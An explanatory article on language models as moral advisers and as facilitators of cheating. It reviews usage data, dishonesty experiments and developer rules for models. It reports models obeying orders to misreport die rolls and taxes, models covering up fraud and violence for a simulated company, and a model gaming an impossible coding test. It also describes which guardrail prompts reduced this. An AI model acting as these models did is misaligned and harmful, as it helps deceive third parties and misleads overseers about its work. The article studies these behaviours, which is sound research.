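# Large language models as moral advisers, compared with AI as a facilitator of unethical behaviour

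## What it means for an AI to give moral advice

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on text that write answers to requests in ordinary language. People use them for information, for finished work such as letters and code, and for advice, including moral advice about what is right or what one person owes another. Psychologists and economists study how a model arrives at moral advice and whether anyone acts on it. They have studied the related question of how AI helps people do wrong for longer.

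Suppose a man is selling a car whose gearbox slips once the engine is hot, which a short test drive won't reveal. The repair costs £1,200. He asks a chatbot whether he has to tell the buyer. The model answers that he should, because the buyer cannot discover the fault and will have to pay for the repair. It also suggests a sentence about the fault for the listing and a lower price. A woman selling the same car with the same fault doesn't ask whether she should disclose it. She tells the model to write a listing that sounds candid but draws the reader's attention away from the gearbox, and it does so in a few seconds.

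For the man, the model is an adviser. It gives him prescriptive advice, meaning advice about what to aim for or what to do, which he can ignore. For the woman, it is a facilitator, meaning an AI that makes a wrong act easier, cheaper or more comfortable for the person who wants to benefit from it. She had decided to hide the fault before she typed anything, and lacked only the text and perhaps the willingness to write it herself. Composing a misleading sentence word by word has a moral cost, the guilt or damage to self-image that a person expects from acting wrongly, and she may have avoided some of it by using the model. The two cases therefore raise different questions, namely whether the advice was good and influenced the man, and whether the woman would have hidden the fault without the model's help.

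### Describing, predicting and prescribing

The literature on business analytics separates three jobs that an analyst can do with the same records. Descriptive work reports what happened, for instance what cars with a known gearbox fault sold for last year. Predictive work estimates what will happen: this car, with the fault disclosed, will probably fetch £3,000. Prescriptive work recommends an action. A common way to write the prescriptive problem is to look through a set *A* of permitted actions for the one with the highest expected value:

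*a\** = the action *a* in *A* that maximises E[*V*(*a*, *Y*) | *x*]

*x* is what the adviser knows, *Y* is what remains uncertain (such as whether the buyer will complain), and *V* gives each outcome a score. Prediction supplies only the probabilities of *Y*. In a firm, the manager supplies *V*, which is usually profit, and *A*, which is whatever the law and the budget allow.

The man with the gearbox has specified neither, and his question is really about them. Suppose, with invented figures, that he gets £4,200 if he keeps quiet but runs a one-in-ten risk of a dispute that costs him £2,000 in fees, so he can expect £4,000. If he discloses, he gets £3,000. If *V* counts only his own money, silence is better by £1,000. If *V* also includes the buyer's loss of £1,200, with a weight *w* for how much a pound of the buyer's money counts against a pound of his, silence is worth 4,000 − 1,200*w*,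 and disclosure is better once *w* exceeds about 0.83. Someone who thinks that deceiving a buyer is simply not allowed doesn't need this calculation, because that view removes silence from *A*. On either approach the recommendation depends on a moral judgement that no sales record contains, so a model that answers "tell the buyer" has supplied that judgement itself.

Advice can prescribe an action without being moral advice. "Tell the buyer, or you may end up in court" prescribes an action but appeals only to the seller's interest. The same instruction is moral advice when the reason for it is the seller's obligation to the buyer. Counts of how often people ask AI for guidance mostly don't separate the two kinds of advice, and many of the requests they include concern the asker's own health or career.

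Analysis usually starts from a goal that somebody has already set. Goal-setting determines what should go into *V*, and planning then works out the steps. Both can have moral content that nobody asked about. If the seller's goal is "the best price by Friday", the plan may include, without comment, not telling the buyer about the gearbox. It will not include that step if his goal is a sale he would be happy to explain to the buyer afterwards.

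Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, argue that people increasingly use AI to choose goals as well as to reach them. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game with 144 free trials. In each trial, the player picks one of six potions to brew and guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients, with no reward for preferring any potion to another. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one solution or performed poorly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Choosing a potion is very different from making decisions about a career or marriage, and the researchers say the result still needs to be confirmed in applied settings. If it did hold there, many people who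 asked the same model what to aim for would get a narrower range of goals than they would have found for themselves.

### How much advice people ask for

The largest records of what people ask come from the AI companies, which use automatic classifiers so that nobody reads the messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Their classifier labelled a message Asking if the user wanted information or advice, Doing if they wanted the model to produce something, and Expressing if they wanted neither. In July 2024, Asking and Doing had equal shares, and Expressing had just under 8%. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% of messages and Expressing to 13.8%, while Doing had fallen to 34.6%.

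The Asking category is too broad to show a move from tasks to advice, since it includes both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan. A second classification, by topic, comes closer to separating factual questions from requests for advice. Its Practical Guidance category covers help that depends on the particular user, such as tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans, and its Seeking Information category covers facts that would be the same for anyone. Practical Guidance stayed at roughly 29% of messages over the year, while Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%, so the growth in Asking seems to come mostly from people looking things up. Practical Guidance is itself a loose measure of advice, since more than a third of it is tutoring or teaching. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection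 made up 1.9%.

ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day a year later. Requests for practical guidance held steady at 29% of messages, so their number rose nearly sixfold, from about 130 million a day to about 760 million.

The updates from 2026 do not change this much. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside work, where asking is still the largest category. This is a difference between settings, not the swing back towards tasks over time that the title suggests. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026, but it also defines Asking as seeking information or clarification, which does not isolate advice. In October, Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reported that about one in five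 consumer messages is a request to look something up, roughly the same share as writing, and that the increase was smaller than in earlier data.

A narrower definition gives a smaller but more relevant figure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. From a million conversations held in March and April 2026, the company kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and its classifier identified roughly 38,000 of them (6%) as seeking personal guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Ethics was one of five other domains that made up most of the rest.

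Moral questions may still be common despite the low figure for ethics, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to report a colleague's padded expenses may well count under career, and one about what someone owes an estranged parent under relationships. The ethics figure would mainly cover conversations in which the moral question dominated.

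Anthropic's 6% figure is not directly comparable with an earlier one from the company. Iyer (2025), in *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, reported Anthropic's finding that people turned to Claude for emotional support and personal advice 2.9% of the time. That figure combined advice with emotional support, while the 6% figure, from less than a year later, covered requests about what to do in any area of personal life, from medication to credit card debt. The different definitions could account for the entire increase.

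Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots. Their sources include the 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and a 2025 release from the polling company Ipsos, which reported that nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice. The Ipsos figure covers one point in time, so it cannot show an increase on its own. The institute has also found that people are very likely to follow the guidance a model gives them, but this finding doesn't measure how many people ask for it.

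The evidence suggests that people often ask language models for advice and that the number of these requests has grown greatly, but not that advice now makes up a larger share of use. None of these sources has a proper count of requests for moral advice.

### Four roles, and two directions

Behavioural ethics, the study of how people act under temptation, distinguishes four roles that an AI can play in someone's conduct: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. All four can arise when someone sells a faulty car. The AI is a role model if the seller reads a hundred machine-written listings, notices that none mentions a fault, and concludes that this is normal. It is an adviser if it tells the seller what to do. It is a partner if they work on the deception together, with the seller supplying the facts and the AI the wording. It is a delegate if the seller lets it handle the whole sale, including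 dealing with buyers.

Role models and advisers influence what the seller believes is acceptable. The seller may imitate a role model, or follow an adviser's recommendation and take comfort in sharing the responsibility. Partners and delegates enable the seller by making it easier to act on an existing wish, without changing the seller's beliefs. Delegation means handing a task to another person or a machine to do on one's behalf. It also appeals because the seller can name a result ("get me £4,200") without asking how the delegate got it or meeting the buyer. Much of the experimental work on delegation examines this kind of convenient ignorance.

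None of the four roles is inherently good or bad. An adviser can tell the man to keep quiet about the fault, perhaps adding that buyers of old cars know the risks. A delegate can write an honest listing, or refuse to write a dishonest one. An adviser that talks a hesitant seller into hiding the fault has done more harm than a delegate that refuses to hide it. This is easy to overlook because most of the research grew out of a worry about corruption, which can make enabling seem bad and advising seem good.

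This complicates any comparison between moral advice and facilitation, because the two usually differ both in the machine's role (adviser or delegate) and in the direction of its influence (towards honesty or towards cheating). Suppose an experiment found that advice to be honest barely changed what sellers did, while a delegate that followed their instructions greatly increased cheating. Advice may be weak, or people may be easier to move towards their own profit than away from it, whatever role the machine plays. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to hold either role or direction fixed, for example by giving some participants advice to be honest and others advice to cheat, in the same task and for the same pay.

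A model can also go from adviser to partner within a single conversation. In a harmless example from Chatterji and colleagues, a question about how to recover from a sports injury counts as Asking, while a request for a printable recovery plan counts as Doing. The man with the gearbox makes the same shift if, after hearing that he should tell the buyer, he types, "Then how do I word it so that nobody asks?" This still looks like a request for advice, but if the model supplies the wording, it becomes his partner.

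Usage data suggest that guidance and delegation often occur together. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with outside research groups, a Stanford University laboratory found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal and financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, so people seem to choose their own goals most of the time rather than leave the choice to the model. When someone's goal is bad, they need moral advice that questions it, which a model cannot give if it treats every stated goal as settled.

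### Two tasks that put money on a moral choice

Researchers could run a vignette experiment, asking people to imagine the gearbox situation and say what they would do. Its weakness is that people can claim they would be honest without giving anything up. In an incentivised experiment, their choices have real monetary consequences. Much of this research uses two tasks, each of which isolates one part of the seller's problem.

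In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher report. Like the seller, the participant can profit by lying about something the other side cannot check. Anyone may roll a six, so a single report cannot prove a lie, but a group's reports can be compared with what chance predicts. If everyone is honest, each face should come up about one time in six, and the average should be about 3.5. With 200 honest participants, the average will typically differ from 3.5 by about 0.12, so a reported average of 3.8 is hard to attribute to luck.

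The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many people lied. If every liar claims a six, and *p* is the share of people with a lower roll who lie, the expected share of reported sixes is 1/6 + (5/6)*p*. If a third of the group reports a six, *p* is 0.2, so an estimated one in five of those who could gain by lying did. But some people tell smaller lies, such as claiming a five after rolling a two, and the estimate misses them. Some versions of the task show the roll on a screen that the experimenter can also see. This identifies each liar but removes the privacy that made lying safe.

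The dictator game still involves a conflict of interest, but no lying. One participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to someone else, who cannot refuse the offer. Because the recipient cannot retaliate either, it is hard to explain giving as strategic, and researchers treat the amount given as a measure of generosity or a sense of fairness. Maier and colleagues used a similar task. Their participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how to split the prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's split. Participants who decided without an adviser gave £30.40 on average, a little under a third.

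What moral advice can change depends on the task. In the die-roll task, almost everyone already knows the honest answer, so advice can only strengthen or weaken their resolve to give it. The dictator game has no correct answer. Keeping the whole sum breaks no rule, and participants may not know what would be fair, so advice can change their view of what is right as well as their willingness to act on it. The car seller's problem has elements of both. He knows that a listing that hides the fault would mislead buyers, but he may be unsure how much of the £1,200 he ought to bear.

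## How AI facilitates unethical behaviour, and why research began there

The woman who asked a chatbot for a misleading car listing might have got one without asking for it explicitly. If she had entered the car's details, including the gearbox fault, and typed "Write a listing that gets me £4,200 by Friday", the model might still have left the fault out, because a listing that mentions it is unlikely to fetch that price.

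Suppose a woman is selling a car with a faulty gearbox, and the AI she asks to write the listing hides the fault. She wants the money, so she has a reason to mislead the buyer. Because the AI writes the listing, she doesn't have to create the false impression herself. She asks for a result without saying how to get it, so nobody has to put the dishonest part into words. The AI complies, whereas a friend helping with the listing might have asked about the gearbox. After the sale, she can tell herself that she never asked anyone to lie. People wanted money before AI existed, but AI can make each later step easier.

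### Moral cost as an inequality

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, explain this process through moral cost, in which they include looking dishonest to other people. The lower the cost, the more likely people are to cheat. A simple inequality expresses the idea. A person cheats if

*G* > *M* + *pF*

*G* is the gain, *M* is the moral cost in money, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. For someone who delegates, *M* could be written as

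*M* = *M*₀ × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *v*)

*M*₀ is the moral burden of telling the lie oneself. Distance removes a share *d* of that burden, because someone or something else tells the lie. Vagueness removes a share *v* of what remains, because the person never has to state the lie explicitly.

Köbis and colleagues used the die-roll task and paid one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so *G* was 25 cents for a participant who cheated as much as possible. Nobody faced a fine, so *pF* was zero. Making the eight false reports in person might feel as bad to a participant as losing 40 cents. This figure is invented, as are the discounts of a quarter for distance and a half for vagueness.

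| How the participant reports | Moral cost | Gain from cheating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters each number in person | 40 cents | 25 cents | Honest |
| Writes a rule: "whatever the roll, report 6" | 40 × 0.75 = 30 cents | 25 cents | Honest |
| Turns a dial to "maximise profit" | 30 × 0.5 = 15 cents | 25 cents | Cheats |

The participant has the same conscience in all three rows. With these discounts, someone whose *M*₀ is below 25 cents cheats with every reporting method, while someone whose *M*₀ is between about 33 and 67 cents cheats only with the dial. If most people fall within the second range, a new interface can make a mostly honest group mostly dishonest without changing anybody's values.

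Outside the laboratory, *pF* is rarely zero, and delegating to a machine could raise it. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

A human helper also takes on the guilt of lying, but most of the profit goes to someone else, so the helper may well refuse. Köbis and colleagues reason that a machine does not feel this guilt, so only its safeguards can stop it from helping.

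### Moral wiggle room

Economists had evidence that vagueness makes it easier to be selfish well before anyone tested this with AI. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007, usually cited as Dana, Weber and Kuang) gave people ways to leave the link between their actions and the outcomes uncertain, and called the resulting freedom to act selfishly moral "wiggle room". Their experiment used a dictator game with two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid each player $5. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would receive $4 more.

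In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but the other player's payments had an even chance of being swapped, in which case A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click, and 86% of these took the $6, accepting an even chance that the other player would get only $1. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the other player's, 37% chose the fair option, half the rate in the transparent game.

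Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people avoided the information just because they couldn't be bothered to click. Dictators opened one of two folders, so finding out and not finding out took the same effort. Payments were also arranged so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of dictators avoided the information. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them dictators, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) gives a better estimate, combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people simply received the information. That is less than half the drop in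 the original experiment, but still substantial.

It is less clear why this happens. Kuang and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some people sincerely believe fairness demands less of them when they don't know the consequences. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, object that the original paper conflated several explanations. They distinguish expected damage to one's reputation, a changed sense of what other people consider appropriate, and anticipated guilt. The explanation matters for moral advice. Telling people what fairness requires may achieve little if they already know and are avoiding guilt by not looking at the consequences, but an adviser could dispute the belief that the rules are looser under uncertainty.

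People can also interpret the rules themselves in their own favour. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of participants did equal work stuffing envelopes but earned credit at different, openly arbitrary rates. The better-paid member of each pair divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. These participants then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain. After exclusions, 39% of them favoured the stranger with the higher rate, whereas people who had not first divided their own earnings split the money equally. Some participants apparently came to believe in the idea of fairness that had benefited them.

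### Letting the machine fill in the method

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, which had more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. In their first study, they randomly assigned 597 people to report ten die rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6". Others chose whether to train the machine on example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest turned a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

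In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could report for themselves or delegate to the machine. About half delegated. The results below cover only those who delegated and the group that had no machine.

| How people reported | Share who were honest, both studies |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% |
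| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

The 95% is probably high for a die-roll task, because the rolls appeared on a screen. That doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since they all saw the rolls the same way.

The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers. They had expected writing a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" to feel much like lying in person, because the rule states the lie in full. Distance alone therefore seems to make lying feel less wrong. However, the experiment cannot distinguish this from another possibility, that lying through a rule feels like a single decision made in advance, while lying in person means facing a real roll and misreporting it each time.

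The further fall to around 50% and then to about 15% fits the idea that vagueness matters, though the vagueness differs somewhat from that in the dictator game. A dictator who didn't click did not know what the other player would receive. People choosing training data seem to have known what they would get, and the interface mainly let them avoid saying it. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common expectations were accurate.

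Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate the researchers observed. But random turning would also have put only 14% of people at maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Society, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, or roughly 28 to 42% of everyone who used it. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the labels to describe only how much to prioritise profit, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The dial did increase cheating, but some people who chose the middle settings may have thought they were balancing two reasonable aims rather than telling a moderate lie.

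The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate to the machine when they could give it vague instructions, through training data or a goal, but about half delegated with every interface. People who wanted an excuse to cheat apparently did not seek out the interface that offered one, but they used it when it was there, so the design of the interface matters more than finding a few determined cheats.

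### Who carries out an order to cheat

The first two studies used a simple program that adjusted numbers as instructed, not a language model. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot, and also reported the rolls themselves. Participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, much the same share as with written rules and far less than with the dial. Independent human raters put the share at 40%, so some participants may have understated how much cheating they had asked for or hinted at.

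There was no clear evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human, although much of the concern about AI as a facilitator assumes that they would. The die-roll studies establish only the weaker claim that people ask machines to cheat more than they cheat on their own, since asking another person may have the same effect.

The larger difference was in how the agents responded. Another 975 participants acted as human agents and had a financial reason to obey. One of their instructions, picked at random, would earn them 5 cents for every report that matched what its writer wanted. If ordered to report ten sixes, an honest agent would match only the two real sixes and earn 10 cents instead of 50. Even so, by the Max Planck Society's figures, human agents obeyed only 42% of orders to cheat fully, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. To check that people had not worded their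 orders to machines more persuasively, the researchers swapped the instructions without telling the agents. GPT-4 still complied with orders written for humans, and many humans still refused orders written for machines.

Cheating can increase when agents comply more often, even if people are no more willing to ask for it. About 14% of the instructions written for the chatbot asked for full cheating. At that rate, 100 people would give 14 such instructions, of which human agents would carry out about six and GPT-4 about 13. Köbis and colleagues add that people will delegate more often because machines are cheap and accessible, which would increase the number of both honest and dishonest requests.

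Cheating on a die roll takes money from a research budget, and some participants may not see much wrong with that. The fourth study therefore used a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 and declared nothing kept 35 cents that would otherwise have gone to the charity.

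In this study, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Human raters saw no such difference in the instructions. The researchers also excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited for writing unusable instructions, often because they had misunderstood the tax, so the gap of about two percentage points should be treated with some caution.

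Orders to declare nothing again met with more obedience from machines, 61% against 26% for humans. The full results, which Köbis and colleagues give in their working paper, make the contrast look rather different:

| Response to an order to declare nothing | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of the income | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

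In this task, humans and machines were equally likely to be completely honest. Among the rest, most humans declared some of the income, while nearly all the machines declared none, so human agents limited the damage more often. Human agents look better in the die-roll task, where those who did not obey were usually honest.

The last step, in which the person feels less responsible afterwards, has the weakest support. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and related feelings, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Reduced guilt or responsibility is still a plausible explanation for what people did, but researchers did not observe it directly in these studies. The amounts at stake were also so small that many participants may have felt little guilt to begin with.

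### Which guardrails worked

The researchers then tried to stop four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) from obeying orders to cheat. Without a warning, Llama obeyed 79% of these orders in the die-roll task and the other models obeyed 98%. The researchers wrote three increasingly direct warnings. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest, and the strictest was a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt (background instructions that a company gives a model and users don't see) or at the end of the user's message.

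GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the explicit prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more heavily to please users, but say the reason is unclear.

In the tax task, the models cheated less to begin with, perhaps because they had learned in training to be cautious about a wrong as familiar as tax evasion. The prohibition in the user's message again worked best. When milder warnings were placed there, every model except Llama also made mostly honest declarations. The task-specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

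The most effective guardrail, a prohibition of the specific kind of cheating at the end of the user's request, is also the least practical. Someone who wants to cheat will not add it, so software would have to do so automatically. Somebody would also have to write a prohibition for each kind of cheating in advance. That is feasible for a tax-filing service, where the likely lies are predictable, but harder for a general chatbot, which could be asked to write a misleading car listing or pad an expense claim.

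Other safeguards would change what the user can do. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions, and always letting people do the task themselves. After trying both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

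### Do newer models behave differently?

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the evidence on their successors comes from other tasks. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a simulated company's profits. Twelve followed instructions to cover up fraud and violence in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed 98% of the orders to cheat at dice, so a model's willingness to cheat for a few cents is a poor guide to how it will respond to a serious crime.

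Newer models can also cheat when nobody has told them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 120 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103. Earlier in the same study, both models had rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, so a model's answers about cheating do not reliably predict what it will do. When a person delegates with a vague goal, such as a program that passes the tests, whether the result is honest depends on which model they use.

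Some newer models also reason at length before they answer, which may help. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral trade-offs in which being honest meant giving something up, and found that reasoning made several model families more honest. They contrast this with earlier findings that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. But the study tested whether models are honest when nobody tells them to lie, which may not predict whether they will refuse a user's order to lie.

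The 93% compliance rate is therefore best read as a result about GPT-4 in a dice game. The findings about the dial and the training data should remain valid longer, because they concern people's choices and the machine involved was simple.

### Has research concentrated on misconduct?

Research on machines and selfishness predates language models. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) summarise some of it in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. A survey of more than 90 experiments found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present, and another study found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a person.

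In 2021, behavioural scientists set out the four roles of AI and asked whether machines could corrupt people. They judged AI advisers to be about as corrupting as human ones and worried most about AI delegates, but acknowledged that there was little direct evidence. They mentioned that AI might also promote good conduct, but the experiments they proposed would tempt people to misbehave and have an AI push them further towards it. Some of the same researchers later ran the 2025 delegation experiments, so this emphasis on corruption partly reflects one influential group's programme.

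The claim of an imbalance is reasonably well supported for this line of research, which tests people's honesty with real money, but it is weaker for research on AI and moral behaviour as a whole. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviews the harms and benefits of AI as a delegate, adviser, collaborator and role model. It cites studies of whether chatbots increase charitable giving and whether robots can encourage honesty, and a 2021 survey of robots and virtual agents designed to prompt helpful behaviour. Much of this work comes from marketing and robotics, and someone who reads only the experiments on cheating could easily miss it.

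Delegating a decision to a machine does not always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegation encouraged prosocial behaviour in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated others about as generously when a partner had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model (averaging 0.53 on a prosociality index) as when the model had taken over at random (0.55).

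One possible reason for the emphasis on misconduct is that cheating is easy to measure. The die-roll task has a correct answer, takes a few minutes and predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling, and researchers have used it in hundreds of studies. This can't be the whole explanation, since the dictator game measures generosity just as easily. It does help to explain why researchers have neglected moral advice in particular. They can count false sixes without taking a moral position, but judging advice about a sick parent requires a standard that other people may reject.

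Harm also attracts attention, which probably brings funding. Köbis and colleagues open with real cases: a ride-hailing algorithm that prompted drivers to relocate to create surge prices, a rent-setting program involved in unlawful price fixing, and a writing tool that produced false product reviews. Good advice leaves no comparable record. If a chatbot persuades a seller to mention a faulty gearbox, there is no victim to file a complaint or lawsuit that researchers could cite.

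The most convincing reason that research on AI advice started late is that capable AI advisers are new. Researchers can study delegation with a dial and a few lines of code, but to study a conversation about what someone ought to do, they need a machine that can hold one. Köbis and colleagues had planned to use Llama 2, released in 2023, as one of their agents, but dropped it because it ignored instructions or wrote unrelated text, even though the task was only to report ten die rolls. Before such models improved, researchers could show people written advice, and some tested whether advice in favour of lying made people lie, but they could not study the back-and-forth that people now have with chatbots. The lack of capable advisers explains why research on advice started late better than it explains why research began with unethical behaviour, because a short written message can encourage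 honesty as easily as dishonesty.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the field, though it is hard to say by how much. Guo and colleagues consider benefits as well as harms, and Maier and colleagues' charity experiment used money to test whether a conversation with an AI could make people more generous. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still expects delegation to increase dishonesty, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users, but it also calls for research on how to increase the benefits of delegation. Tests of newer models on fraud and impossible coding tasks have added misconduct by the models themselves to the literature. Studies of good influence are becoming more common, but so are studies of bad behaviour, so the balance between them may have changed less than the range of questions.

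## What language models recommend when asked a moral question

When a man selling a car with a faulty gearbox asks a chatbot whether he has to tell the buyer, the answer depends on the text the model learned from, the human preferences its developer tuned it to satisfy, the developer's written rules, and the wording of the question. The model doesn't look the answer up, and its developer probably never decided what it should say about used cars. Any of these four influences can change the advice for reasons that have nothing to do with the buyer.

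### From training text to a recommendation

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. To predict how an argument about honesty continues, the model has to learn a good deal about how people make such arguments. The collection includes sermons, philosophy, advice columns and forum posts arguing that buyers should get their own mechanic to inspect a car, so the model learns many moral outlooks rather than one. At this stage it only continues text, so it might follow the seller's question with a similar question from another seller instead of an answer.

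The developer then tunes the model to behave as an assistant, partly by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which they prefer. From many such choices, a second program learns to give each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred to the other about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the model until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

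Raters often prefer an answer because they think it is right, so their moral judgement influences the model. Their liking for tact and reassurance also influences it, and the score doesn't separate the two. Suppose a seller asks whether to tell a buyer about a faulty gearbox, and 73% of raters prefer "You may feel better if you're open with the buyer" to "Keeping quiet would be cheating him". The first answer gets the higher score, even if the second would be more likely to persuade the seller to mention the fault.

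Developers use written rules to train language models, and businesses that build products on those models can add background instructions of their own. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company's rules for its model Claude are a crucial part of training and directly shape how Claude behaves. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should plainly say no. Without that instruction, it should present both sides of the debate. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same moral question and get different advice because they used different apps.

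### What the developers tell their models

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If the question is whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly call slavery wrong, as it should any fundamental violation of human rights. OpenAI defends this approach on the grounds that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but concedes that the approach may be controversial because a model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong.

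OpenAI's worked examples are stricter about moralising than the general rule suggests. If someone asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder, the model should give the advantages of each. OpenAI marks an answer that favours adoption on ethical grounds as a violation, because its "overly moralistic tone" might put off people with good reasons for choosing a breeder. It also counts false neutrality as a violation, so the model should simply say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

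Respect for autonomy can also require a model to let users answer a question themselves. When a user wonders whether a relationship is over, OpenAI approves of a reply that asks when things started to feel different. It rejects one that tells the user it's over and time to move on, because that reply "answers the question for the user".

These rules fit public controversies better than private dilemmas. The seller's question is less contested than euthanasia and less settled than slavery. OpenAI wants straightforward answers where there is no moral ambiguity, which would favour "yes, tell the buyer". But the model must first judge whether the case is unambiguous, which is a moral judgement it can't make just by following a rule about when to be neutral.

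OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revised rules rest on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a strong default. Users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because they seem likely to welcome it. This guards against sycophancy, a model's tendency to approve of what the user already thinks or wants.

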